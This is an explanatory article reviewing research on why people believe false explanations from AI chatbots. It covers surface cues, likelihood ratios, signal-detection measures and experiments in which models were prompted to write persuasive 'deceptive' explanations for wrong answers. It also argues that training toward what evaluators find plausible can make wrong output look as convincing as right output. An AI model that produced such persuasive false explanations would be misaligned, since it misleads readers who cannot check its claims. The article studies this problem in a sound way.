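# Textual features that make false AI explanations convincing

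## What readers can judge from the text, and how belief in it is measured

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually give reasons with their answers. If someone asks whether a headline is true, the model gives a verdict and a few sentences supporting it. Those sentences are the model's explanation, whether or not they reflect how it reached the verdict. When the answer is wrong, the reader often has only this text to judge it by. Researchers in psychology, computer science and philosophy have studied which features of these explanations lead people to believe them.

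Some experiments use mistakes that models made without being asked to. Many others use texts that a model wrote when asked to argue for the wrong side of a question. In both cases, an explanation is deceptive if it supports a false answer or opposes a true one, regardless of intent.

### A wrong answer about a black box

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) includes a reply from GPT-3, a model now many generations old, to the question of whether the black box in an aeroplane is black. The reply is yes, because the box is "painted with a corrosion-proof aluminium paint, commonly known as matte black". Flight recorders are bright orange, which makes them easier to find after a crash. Yet the paper's figure labels this reply honest and labels a reply that correctly gives the colour as orange deceptive. Either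 the labels are swapped or the false reply fooled the people who collected it.

The stated facts are not true, because the paint is a fabricated specific, meaning an invented name, number, event, study or citation that a text offers as support. The conclusion still follows from them, since a box with matte black paint would be black. The explanation therefore has logical validity, which requires only that the conclusion follow from the stated reasons, true or not. It lacks soundness, which also requires the reasons to be true.

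An explanation can also have the opposite fault. "Yes, because investigators everywhere call it the black box" gives a true reason, but the conclusion that the box is black follows only if we assume that things have the colour in their names. A missing premise or step like this is an omission, and a charitable reader may supply it without noticing.

The paint reply looks reliable because it names a material, gives an engineering purpose, and uses the phrase "commonly known as," which makes readers feel they should already know the term. These are surface cues, properties that readers can notice without checking the argument. Other surface cues include length, technical vocabulary, and fluency. Fluency usually means how easily people read and process a text, but in some rating studies it means how well the sentences connect. Expressed confidence is the certainty that the wording conveys, which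 can differ considerably from the probability the model assigns to its answer.

A reader who knows nothing about aircraft cannot tell from the text whether its facts are true. If they reason correctly that the colour follows from the paint, they will reach the false answer.

A reader can judge an explanation by its argument, checking whether the reasons are true and support the answer, or rely instead on cues such as tone or detail. Social psychologists have long based persuasion experiments on this distinction, which is more about how someone reads than about parts of the text. Whether a citation serves as part of the argument or as a surface cue depends on whether the reader looks it up, and the same reader may well check the first step of an explanation and take the rest on trust.

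### When a surface cue is good evidence

People who cannot check the substance of a claim have to judge it by other cues. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the modern version the novice/expert problem. He asks how people with no usable opinions of their own in a field can be justified in believing one supposed expert over another. He imagines a stranger in the street who makes a sophisticated mathematical claim. Whether a passer-by should believe it depends partly on whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old, although the stranger's identity has no bearing on the proof.

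Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to judge rival experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as formal credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records. One objection is that weighing this evidence well requires the expertise the novice lacks. Someone reading an AI explanation on a screen also lacks most of this evidence. They may remember how often the system was right before, but they have to judge everything else from the writing.

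Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a cue in the writing should move such a reader. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(cue | correct) / P(cue | wrong)

The prior odds are the odds, before the reader notices the cue, that the explanation is correct. P(cue | correct) is the share of correct explanations that show the cue, and P(cue | wrong) is the share of wrong ones that do. Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio.

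If a system is right three times in four, the prior odds that an explanation is correct are 3 to 1. If a cue appears in 80% of its correct explanations and 40% of its wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is 2, so seeing the cue raises the odds to 6 to 1 and the chance of being correct from 75% to about 86%. The cue's absence shifts the odds even more. It is missing from 20% of correct explanations and 60% of wrong ones, a ratio of one third, which lowers the odds to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. A reader who knows nothing about the subject therefore does well to pay attention to such a cue.

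If the share of wrong explanations that show the cue rises to 80%, the same as for correct ones, the ratio is 1, and an explanation has a 75% chance of being correct whether or not it shows the cue. This happens even though the correct explanations haven't changed. A reader who learned to rely on the cue when it was informative can't tell from any single text that it no longer is.

Cues also overlap, and their likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the cues occur independently among correct explanations and among wrong ones. Three independent cues with a ratio of 2 each would raise the odds that an explanation is correct eightfold, but three that always appear together would only double the odds. A model that writes in one consistent style tends to produce polish, detail and technical terms together, so a reader who treats each as separate evidence is probably counting some of the evidence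 more than once.

### When wrong text looks as good as right text

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) bases an argument about AI-assisted science on the same ratio. It divides the probability that a result looks convincing when it achieves what its makers claim by the probability that it looks convincing when it doesn't. Most genuine results look convincing, so the numerator is close to 1 and the ratio depends almost entirely on the denominator. People could treat "convincing" as a rough stand-in for "true" as long as convincing fakes were hard to make.

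They argue that generative AI removes that difficulty. Developers train language models to approximate text that people find plausible, then tune them further towards what evaluators like. Unless the training includes verification, nothing in it requires the output to be true. Wrong outputs then look convincing about as often as right ones, so the ratio falls to 1 and looking convincing is no longer evidence that an output is right. They use the term "phantom evidence" for the gap between the weight an observer gives a result and the weight it deserves. They measure it as the logarithm of the ratio the observer assumes minus the logarithm of the true ratio. The reader in the example who still doubles the odds after the true ratio has dropped to 1 has one bit of phantom evidence.

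Their example comes from attempts to reconstruct what people see from recordings of brain activity. If the image generator makes everything look realistic, 95% of genuine reconstructions might look realistic, but so might 90% of spurious ones. Genuine reconstructions would then pass the realism test only 1.06 times as often as spurious ones. If the test is instead whether the output picks out the true image from 100 candidates, genuine reconstructions might pass 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%, a ratio of 90. These numbers are hypothetical, but the same reasoning applies to explanations. How well a text reads can be much weaker evidence that it is correct than whether it passes a test that wrong answers fail. Rewriting the text without new information about the question adds no evidence about the answer.

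Selecting among drafts makes a cue less useful for telling correct explanations from wrong ones. If each wrong draft has a 40% chance of showing the cue and someone picks the draft that best shows it from five independent drafts, the chosen one has a 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, chance of showing it. For correct drafts, which show the cue twice as often, the chance rises to nearly 100%, so the ratio shrinks from 2 to about 1.08. Danry and colleagues also selected among drafts, generating five honest and five deceptive explanations per headline and keeping high-ranking ones. The final honest and deceptive sets showed no statistical difference in word count, sentiment, grade level or subjectivity, so judging by length would not have helped participants tell them apart.

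The best data on how far the ratio has fallen outside the laboratory come from neighbouring kinds of writing. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, compared the complexity of the prose in research preprints with whether the work later passed peer review. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in papers that people wrote unaided, but with a lower chance in papers with signs of AI assistance, where complexity was therefore a misleading cue. They found the same reversal in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. However, publication is a rough proxy for quality, and the study cannot show that AI caused the reversal, since researchers with weak results may use AI more.

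Job applications show why such a cue used to work. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models, tailoring a proposal to the job one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring took effort, and that effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. This fits Michael Spence's signalling theory, in which a signal is informative because it is easier for able people to send. Once models could do the tailoring, it no longer predicted completion. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) also found that cover letters on an online labour platform became less informative, but it found no measurable effect on wages or on how often jobs were filled.

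Galdin and Silbert report that the employers did adapt, becoming much less willing to pay for tailored proposals. But an employer finds out how the job went, while someone who reads an AI explanation and moves on may never learn that it was wrong.

Kamitani and Shirakawa accept the objection that better models will be right more often when they sound right, but only where training ties the output to the truth. They also allow that their argument is weaker wherever independent checks are easy, as with a computer-checked proof. These qualifications seem right. The argument shows what happens to readers if wrong text comes to look as good as right text, and it gives a reason to expect a shift in that direction, but it doesn't measure how far any particular cue has shifted. They also cite a finding that blinded reviewers took 32% of ChatGPT-written scientific abstracts for genuine, but that figure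 concerns who wrote the text, not whether it is true.

### What experiments record

Studies of AI explanations use several measures of belief, and they don't always agree.

Belief change is the difference between a person's ratings before and after the explanation. Danry and colleagues asked people to rate a statement from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), showed them the AI's feedback, and let them revise their rating on a slider that started at their first answer. This method detects small changes, but it treats a drop from 4.6 to 4.1 the same as a drop from 3.2 to 2.7, even though the person stops believing the statement only in the second case.

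Acceptance means the reader judges the AI's answer correct or moves towards it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had high-school graduates judge AI answers to university-entrance problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They paid participants 25 cents for each correct judgement so that agreeing with every answer would cost them money.

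When a reader reports an error in an explanation, the report counts as a detection if the explanation contains an error and as a false alarm if it doesn't. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one AI moral judgement each, about an image and a short text, and asked, "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" Among those shown reasoning that the researchers had checked and found free of errors, 15.5% said yes. Any detection rate has to be compared with a false-alarm rate like this one, because some people will report errors whether or not there are any.

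The same participants rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system ("Would you trust the system to make similar judgments?") on seven-point scales. Agreement and reported trust were strongly correlated, at 0.82. Detection of the flaw was weakly and negatively correlated with both, at −0.29 with agreement and −0.45 with trust. A likely reason is that people bring their own views to a moral question. Someone who likes the verdict may not look hard at the reasoning, and someone who spots the flaw may still think the verdict is right. Danry and colleagues measured trust in more detail, with six questions on the system's ability, benevolence and integrity, but these still concern the system in general, so they are a poor substitute for asking what a person thought of a given text.

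Making participants choose between accepting and rejecting also fails to identify those who would have preferred to do neither. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that wrong advice made participants less likely to suspend judgement. In one experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points and raised confidence by an estimated 46 points on a 100-point scale.

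### Readiness to accept and the ability to tell right from wrong

A cue that makes people accept more wrong answers may make them readier to accept any answer, or it may make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. The invented figures below show the difference. They assume that readers see equal numbers of correct and wrong explanations and accept every one in which they report no error.

| | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Detections | False alarms | d' | c |
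|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 70% | 40% | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| With cue A | 84% | 58% | 42% | 16% | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| With cue B | 61% | 50% | 50% | 39% | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The last two columns come from signal-detection theory, which models an observer who receives noisy evidence and reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, brought it to bear on people who watch AI outputs for errors. Sensitivity, the ability to tell correct explanations from wrong ones, is

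d' = z(detections) − z(false alarms)

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function: it turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. For the plain text, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.30) is −0.524, which gives 0.78. A d' of 0 means that readers report errors just as often in correct explanations as in wrong ones. The threshold, or criterion, is c = −½[z(detections) + z(false alarms)], as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets it out. With detections coded as they are here, a higher c means that a reader needs more provocation before reporting an error, and so accepts more.

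Cue A shifts c substantially but does not change d', so readers accept more explanations, both true and false. Cue B cuts d' by almost two thirds without changing c, but the overall share of explanations that readers accept rises only from 55% to about 56%. An experimenter who recorded only detections would wrongly conclude that A impairs discrimination more than B, because detection falls to 42% with A and to 50% with B.

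z is infinite when a hit or false-alarm rate is 0% or 100%, which can easily happen when a participant judges eight items. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, adding 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of trials.

Real results are less tidy than the table. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only the AI's answer accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. When an explanation in favour of the answer was added, they accepted 74.0% and 58.0%. By the formula, d' rises from 0.16 to 0.44 with the explanation, and it reaches 0.57 for people who read the full reasoning trace of DeepSeek R1, the model that produced the answers. Readers became more willing to accept answers and, if anything, slightly better at telling right from wrong, which doesn't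 quite fit the researchers' description of such explanations as persuasive but not informative. But each condition had only 25 people making eight judgements, and the rise of 0.28 is about the size of its standard error, so the data can't show whether the explanations helped people tell right from wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern. Explanations led people to follow correct advice more often (74.6%, up from 69.9%), but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The study warns against taking this as a sign that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

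Greater readiness to accept AI advice can sometimes improve accuracy. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets in medicine, misinformation and other fields. They counted following correct advice as a hit, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d' the same. When people's first judgement clashed with the AI's, they adopted correct advice only 34% of the time and resisted wrong advice 80% of the time, which gives a d' of about 0.43 and a strong bias towards rejecting advice. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so these people lost accuracy by accepting too little advice as well as by poorly distinguishing correct advice from wrong. In an experiment where half the answers are wrong, the same added readiness loses about as much accuracy as it gains.

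## The effect of giving any reason at all

Readers may find an answer more convincing when it comes with a reason, whatever the reason is. To tell whether a fluent style or an invented statistic persuaded readers, researchers need to know how many would have accepted the answer with any explanation, and how many with none.

### Empty reasons at the copying machine

The best-known evidence is a field experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), with 120 adults at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. Researchers approached strangers at a copying machine and asked to go first to copy 5 or 20 pages. Some gave no reason, some said they were in a rush, and others said "because I have to make copies", which adds no information because the request already implies it. The paper calls this kind of reason "placebic", after the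 placebo, a pill with no active ingredient.

When the researcher had fewer pages than the other person, 60% agreed with no reason given, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. When the researcher had more pages, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%. The empty reason worked almost as well as the real one for a small favour but made no difference for a large one. Langer and colleagues had predicted something like this because they thought people often respond to the familiar form of a request without attending to its meaning, unless granting it takes some effort.

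The experiment is a weak basis for general lessons about reasons. Its six conditions averaged about 20 people each, so the jump from 60% to 93% came from a handful of people. StatsChat's *Say the magic word?* (2024) objects to the popular lesson that "because" is a magic word, and the blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) counts 1,514 citations of the paper, many of them unsceptical. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) repeated the copier requests with other reasons and found that people complied less if the reason was something the requester could control, which is evidence that people do listen to the reason.

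### Empty explanations from computers

Researchers in computing borrowed the idea to test whether explanations from AI systems need any content, with mixed results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several of these studies. In one, empty explanations changed trust as much as real ones, and in another, they strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier compared with no explanation. In a third, however, empty explanations raised trust only when people thought they came from a human. Lee and colleagues similarly found that empty explanations made human content moderators seem less biased but did not help AI moderators. Perhaps people take a pointless reason as a sign of politeness when it comes from a person, but as a sign of a malfunction when it comes from a machine.

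Explanations with real content don't always raise trust either. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people used an optimisation system that gave explanations in pictures, rules or ordinary language. Trust rose with explanations, and the three formats did not differ significantly. But scores for how understandable and predictable the system seemed did not rise, so people may have trusted it more without feeling they understood it better. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations did not increase reported trust in any of its three classifiers. They lowered trust in the most accurate one. For the classifier of medium accuracy, trust fell significantly only when the explanation poorly matched how the classifier worked.

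Most of these systems explained how they reached a result, whereas a chatbot's explanation usually offers reasons to believe its answer, so the reader has more to agree with.

### Separating the explanation from the answer

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on explanations from GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. Eighty people each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. The 16 who saw only the claims were right 61% of the time on claims that the model judged correctly and 49% of the time on claims that it got wrong. Another 16 also saw the model's explanation, and they were right 87% of the time when the model was correct and 35% of the time when it was wrong.

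But the explanation included the model's verdict, which the first group never saw. People might have done just as badly after reading the word "false" without any reasons.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the two. They had 308 American adults answer eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose texts came from GPT-4o. One question was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta's right answer was a single sentence saying no. The version with an explanation added that Brazil has about 213 million of the continent's 440 million people. Each participant saw four right and four wrong answers, with and without explanations, and with and without links to sources. For the answers without sources, the results were:

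| | Right answer alone | Right answer explained | Wrong answer alone | Wrong answer explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Participant was correct | 67.2% | 78.2% | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 4.92 | 5.47 |
| Rating of the justification (1–7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up | 71.4% | 28.2% | 65.3% | 27.6% |

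Participants were correct only 17.2% of the time when Theta explained a wrong answer, but they did little better, at 21.8%, when they saw the wrong answer without an explanation. Most of their errors were therefore not due to the explanation. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer was usually the one participants already found plausible.

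Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 4.6. If we treat the judgements as independent, the first rise is about three times its standard error and the second only about 1.4 times. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. The evidence for a general increase is good, but these figures alone leave some doubt about wrong answers. However, three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and some participants noticed, so the average probably understates the effect of an internally consistent wrong explanation.

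Sensitivity (d') hardly changed, going from −0.33 without explanations to −0.17 with them, a difference about the size of its standard error. The values are negative because participants rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. If each rejected answer counts as a reported error, the criterion c rose from 0.61 to 0.86. A higher c means fewer rejections, so participants became more willing to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Because Theta was right half the time, this did not lower their average accuracy, which was 44.5% without explanations and 47.7% with them.

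More worryingly, participants rated the justifications for wrong answers 5.51 out of 7 and those for right answers 5.52. They were also much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question after reading an explanation, even though asking one might have exposed the error.

Part of the effect may come from distrust of bare answers. Chatbots nearly always explain themselves, so an answer without a reason looks odd, and 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. One complained that "One sentence answers felt incomplete". If people distrust bare answers, comparing them with explained answers makes explanations look more persuasive than they are. The experiment also didn't test empty explanations, such as "No, because the population figures show it", so it can't show whether the 11 points came from the content of the reasons or from their presence.

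### Exam problems that readers could not check

Palod and colleagues compared more kinds of explanation in their experiment with entrance-exam problems, which most participants could not solve. Each of the five groups had 25 people. The first group saw only the AI's answer. The second also saw a one-sided explanation that a separate model had written to defend the answer. The third saw the reasoning trace, which is the text that the model DeepSeek R1 produces before it answers, and the fourth saw a summary of that trace. The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer.

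Their main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
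| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The paper's figures for precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accept) can be used to check the middle column. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the acceptance rate for wrong answers is recall × (1 − precision) / precision. This gives about 53% for the answer alone, 58% for the one-sided explanation, 55% for the trace and 47% for arguments on both sides, all within about a point of the table.

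Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. Their figures for the trace don't support this. Compared with showing the answer alone, adding the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The results for the one-sided explanation fit the claim a little better, with acceptance rising by 13.6 points for right answers and 3.8 points for wrong ones. But with groups this small, the standard error of a difference between two conditions is about 7 points, so the 3.8-point rise could easily be chance. The rises for right answers are about twice their standard error, which is suggestive at best.

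They also write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust over the baseline, but in their own table the answer alone has the highest false trust. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people with limited knowledge can't judge a bare answer. False trust is also a confusing measure, because it falls when people accept more right answers, even if they accept more wrong answers too. The one-sided explanation, for example, has the highest acceptance of wrong answers in the table but lower false trust than the answer alone.

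Other results fit the researchers' worry better. In 83.0% of cases, participants said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the trace, even though the model that wrote the explanation had no part in producing the answer. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged answers correctly less often when they found it helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%). This comparison isn't experimental, since clear and confusing traces probably came from different problems, but it suggests that people are poor judges of whether a trace has helped them.

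The copier experiment raises the question of whether people examine a reason more carefully when more is at stake. Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same amount, while Palod and colleagues paid a bonus for each correct judgement. Explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6 points in one experiment and 3.8 in the other. These figures are close, but the experiments differ in so many other ways that comparing them provides little evidence about the effect of incentives.

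### Giving reasons on both sides

If giving a reason for an answer makes people more likely to accept it, adding a reason against it might cancel the effect. Palod and colleagues found the same overall accuracy, 60.4%, when people saw arguments on both sides as when they saw the trace. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d', was 0.54 with arguments on both sides and 0.57 with the trace. Palod and colleagues nevertheless describe arguments on both sides as the only condition that really improved this ability.

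Si and colleagues had tried the same remedy with GPT-3.5. When its usual one-sided explanation was wrong, showing people arguments on both sides raised their accuracy from 35% to 56%. When the usual explanation was correct, their accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. If we count each judgement as agreeing or disagreeing with the model's original verdict, d', a measure of how well people told correct verdicts from wrong ones, is 0.74 for the one-sided explanation and 0.76 for the two-sided one. People had become more sceptical of the model's verdicts whether they were right or wrong. This helps when a system is often wrong but lowers accuracy when it is usually right.

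### More confidence, hardly more accuracy

Kim and colleagues' participants were more confident when Theta gave an explanation, whether its answer was right or wrong. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a larger rise in confidence. They showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a related follow-up question, and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In a second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Their mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700.

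Hong and Roth count this as a modest gain in accuracy, but the gain is smaller than its standard error. For follow-up questions written by GPT-3.5, accuracy fell slightly. Some volunteers relied on a detail that was irrelevant to the follow-up. One volunteer read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

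Accuracy here means correctly predicting GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was false, so the study doesn't show that explanations made anyone surer of something false. Volunteers also saw the explanations in the second phase, so some of their added confidence may have come from practice in the first. Even so, confidence rose by more than a point on a five-point scale while accuracy rose by only two percentage points, which suggests that people treat having read an explanation as a sign that they understand the system.

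### Arguments for answers that people can judge themselves

Reasons can also backfire. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) used commonsense questions, which readers can answer without an expert. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the official answer was the bedroom. For each of 100 questions, GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against one right and one wrong answer, and people rated each answer's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

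Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 and 0.45 points in the two sets of questions, and lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should say as much as they need to and no more. If someone argues at length that a bedroom is a plausible place to listen to the radio, the listener may wonder why the point needs arguing.

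The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with its own raters, so some of these shifts may reflect a difference between the two groups. The comparison between arguments for and against avoids this problem because the researchers collected both sets of ratings. Wrong answers averaged 2.81 and 2.86 with an argument in favour, and 1.85 and 1.96 with an argument against. Readers were responding to the content of the arguments, since text that merely looked like a reason would have had the same effect in both cases. They also used some judgement of their own, rating right answers about a point higher than wrong ones when both had arguments in favour.

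In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) had 205 people rate their trust in answers to harder questions from a range of academic subjects. The answers came with explanations from Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta. When people said they had relied on the explanation, their trust averaged 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76.

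The first pair of numbers supports only limited conclusions. People who recognised a wrong answer probably said that they had relied on their own knowledge, which removed them from the comparison, and the researchers had also screened out the explanations that seemed least trustworthy. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites both experiments as showing that people often find a model's explanations persuasive even when its prediction is wrong. But Palta and colleagues' arguments defended answers that the researchers had chosen, not a model's predictions. Fan and colleagues never showed anyone a wrong answer without an explanation, so their experiment can't show how much trust the explanation added. Danry and colleagues did compare deceptive explanations of news headlines with wrong labels that had no explanation.

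## Fluent and coherent writing

Almost everything a chatbot writes reads smoothly, including its mistakes. Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily people take in information, and they were studying its effect on belief decades before ChatGPT appeared. In the usual account, features such as clear print or familiar words make a text easy to read, and the reader feels this ease without noticing its cause. If the reader then has to judge whether the text is true and has little other evidence, they take the feeling as a sign that they have seen the claim before, or that it is true.

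### Cities in readable colours

*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) describes a founding experiment on how ease of reading affects whether people judge a statement true. Reber and Schwarz showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", such as "Osorno is in Chile", some of them false, and asked whether each was true. The statements appeared on a white screen, either in colors that were easy to read (blue or red) or in colors that were harder to read (green, yellow or light blue). The students judged the easy-to-read statements true significantly more often than chance, and the harder ones about as often as chance.

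The effect of readable print was small, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of only 0.13. If a reader would accept a doubtful statement 50% of the time, a shift of that size raises the rate to about 55%. The colour of the letters is unrelated to whether a statement is true, so the shift should apply to true and false statements alike. In signal-detection terms, readable print makes people more willing to accept a statement without changing how well they tell true from false.

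Repetition has a larger effect. People rate a claim as more likely to be true when they hear it a second time, even one as obscure as the claim that in Malaya, if a man is jailed for drunkenness, his wife is jailed too (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977, cited in Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues, 2011). Dechêne and colleagues pooled 70 studies of repetition and estimated its effect at 0.49 standard deviations, enough to raise acceptance from 50% to about 69%.

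Psychologists disagree about why people tend to believe claims that are easy to process. Some think that a repeated claim feels easy to process, and people mistake that ease for a memory of having learned the claim somewhere. Others think that people have learned from experience that claims that are easy to process tend to be true. The colour experiment favours the second explanation, because the colour of the letters can make a claim easy to read even if people haven't seen it before. The second explanation also makes the habit look less foolish, since ease is weak evidence of truth if true claims circulate more than false ones.

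Chatbots often state a verdict, argue for it and then restate it, and this repetition may also make their explanations more convincing. But experiments usually leave a gap longer than a paragraph between repetitions. In *Is it all about the feeling?*, people judged statements 10 minutes and one week after first seeing some of them.

### When people discount the feeling

People may discount a feeling of ease or familiarity if they know its source. For example, someone who remembers reading a sentence ten minutes ago can attribute its familiarity to that. People can also learn to distrust ease. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants to associate ease with falsehood, and found the habit of trusting it harder to reverse when they trained people with repeated statements than with colour contrast. *Relative Processing Fluency* (Wänke and Hansen, 2015) discusses ease as something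 people feel relative to other material, which suggests that a smooth text has less effect among equally smooth texts.

On this evidence, knowing that a machine wrote the text and that it always writes this fluently should protect regular chatbot users fairly well. They would also need to learn that easy-to-read text can be false, which is hard because they often don't find out which answers were false. Outside a chatbot, readers may not even know that a model was involved. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers of research abstracts could not reliably tell which ones a language model had written, and one reader attributed a human author's "unnecessarily complicated phrases" to a model.

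### Legibility, simple wording and coherence

People who call AI text fluent may mean that it is legible, that its wording is simple or that its sentences connect well. The colour experiment concerns only legibility.

Legibility is how easily readers can make out the words. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists contrast, fonts and handwriting among the things that affect it. AI makes little difference to legibility, since a website can display human and AI text in the same font. Poor legibility can also lower belief for reasons other than effort. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), reducing the visual clarity of a video lowered the credibility of its message from 6.2 to 5.8 out of 7. But 126 of the 171 people who saw the unclear version thought someone had digitally altered it, compared with 22 of 162 for the clear version, so suspicion of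 tampering could explain the drop.

Simple wording means short, common words and short sentences. Researchers often measure it with the Flesch formula, on which higher scores mean easier text:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

AI text is usually harder to read than human text by measures like this. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) found this in a comparison of several models, with GPT-4's text among the hardest to read, and *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found it in health information. Kusumegi and colleagues found more complex writing in AI-assisted manuscripts in all three preprint archives they studied. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, examined 21.36 million abstracts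 and found that in 2024 the words became sharply more complex while sentence structure became simpler.

This vocabulary may itself make AI text more convincing, even though text that is harder to read should be less convincing. Annotators in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) were somewhat less likely to find errors in complex outputs.

Coherence is how well each sentence follows from the one before. The Flesch formula does not measure it, so reversing the order of an explanation's sentences would ruin the explanation but leave its score unchanged. AI probably does improve coherence in argumentative writing. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had models improve people's arguments and compared the versions on 57 automatic measures. The models shortened the texts, used longer words, merged sentences and raised the scores for coherence and persuasion. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*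 (2026), however, reports that human narratives scored higher than models' narratives on a combined measure of coherence. Explanations resemble arguments more than stories, so the *CLEAR* result is more relevant, although automatic scores only approximate what readers experience.

The colour experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much AI prose persuades, because it changed a property that AI does not change. Coherence also differs from colour because it depends partly on what the explanation says. An explanation that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere, so readers have a good reason to prefer one that doesn't.

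### Errors without clumsy prose

Awkward writing used to be a useful warning of errors. Early machine translation, for example, often produced clumsy sentences. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Martindale and Carpuat that users reacted strongly to clumsy translations but much less to smooth ones that lost part of the meaning. That reaction protects people from mistranslations only as long as mistranslations tend to be clumsy.

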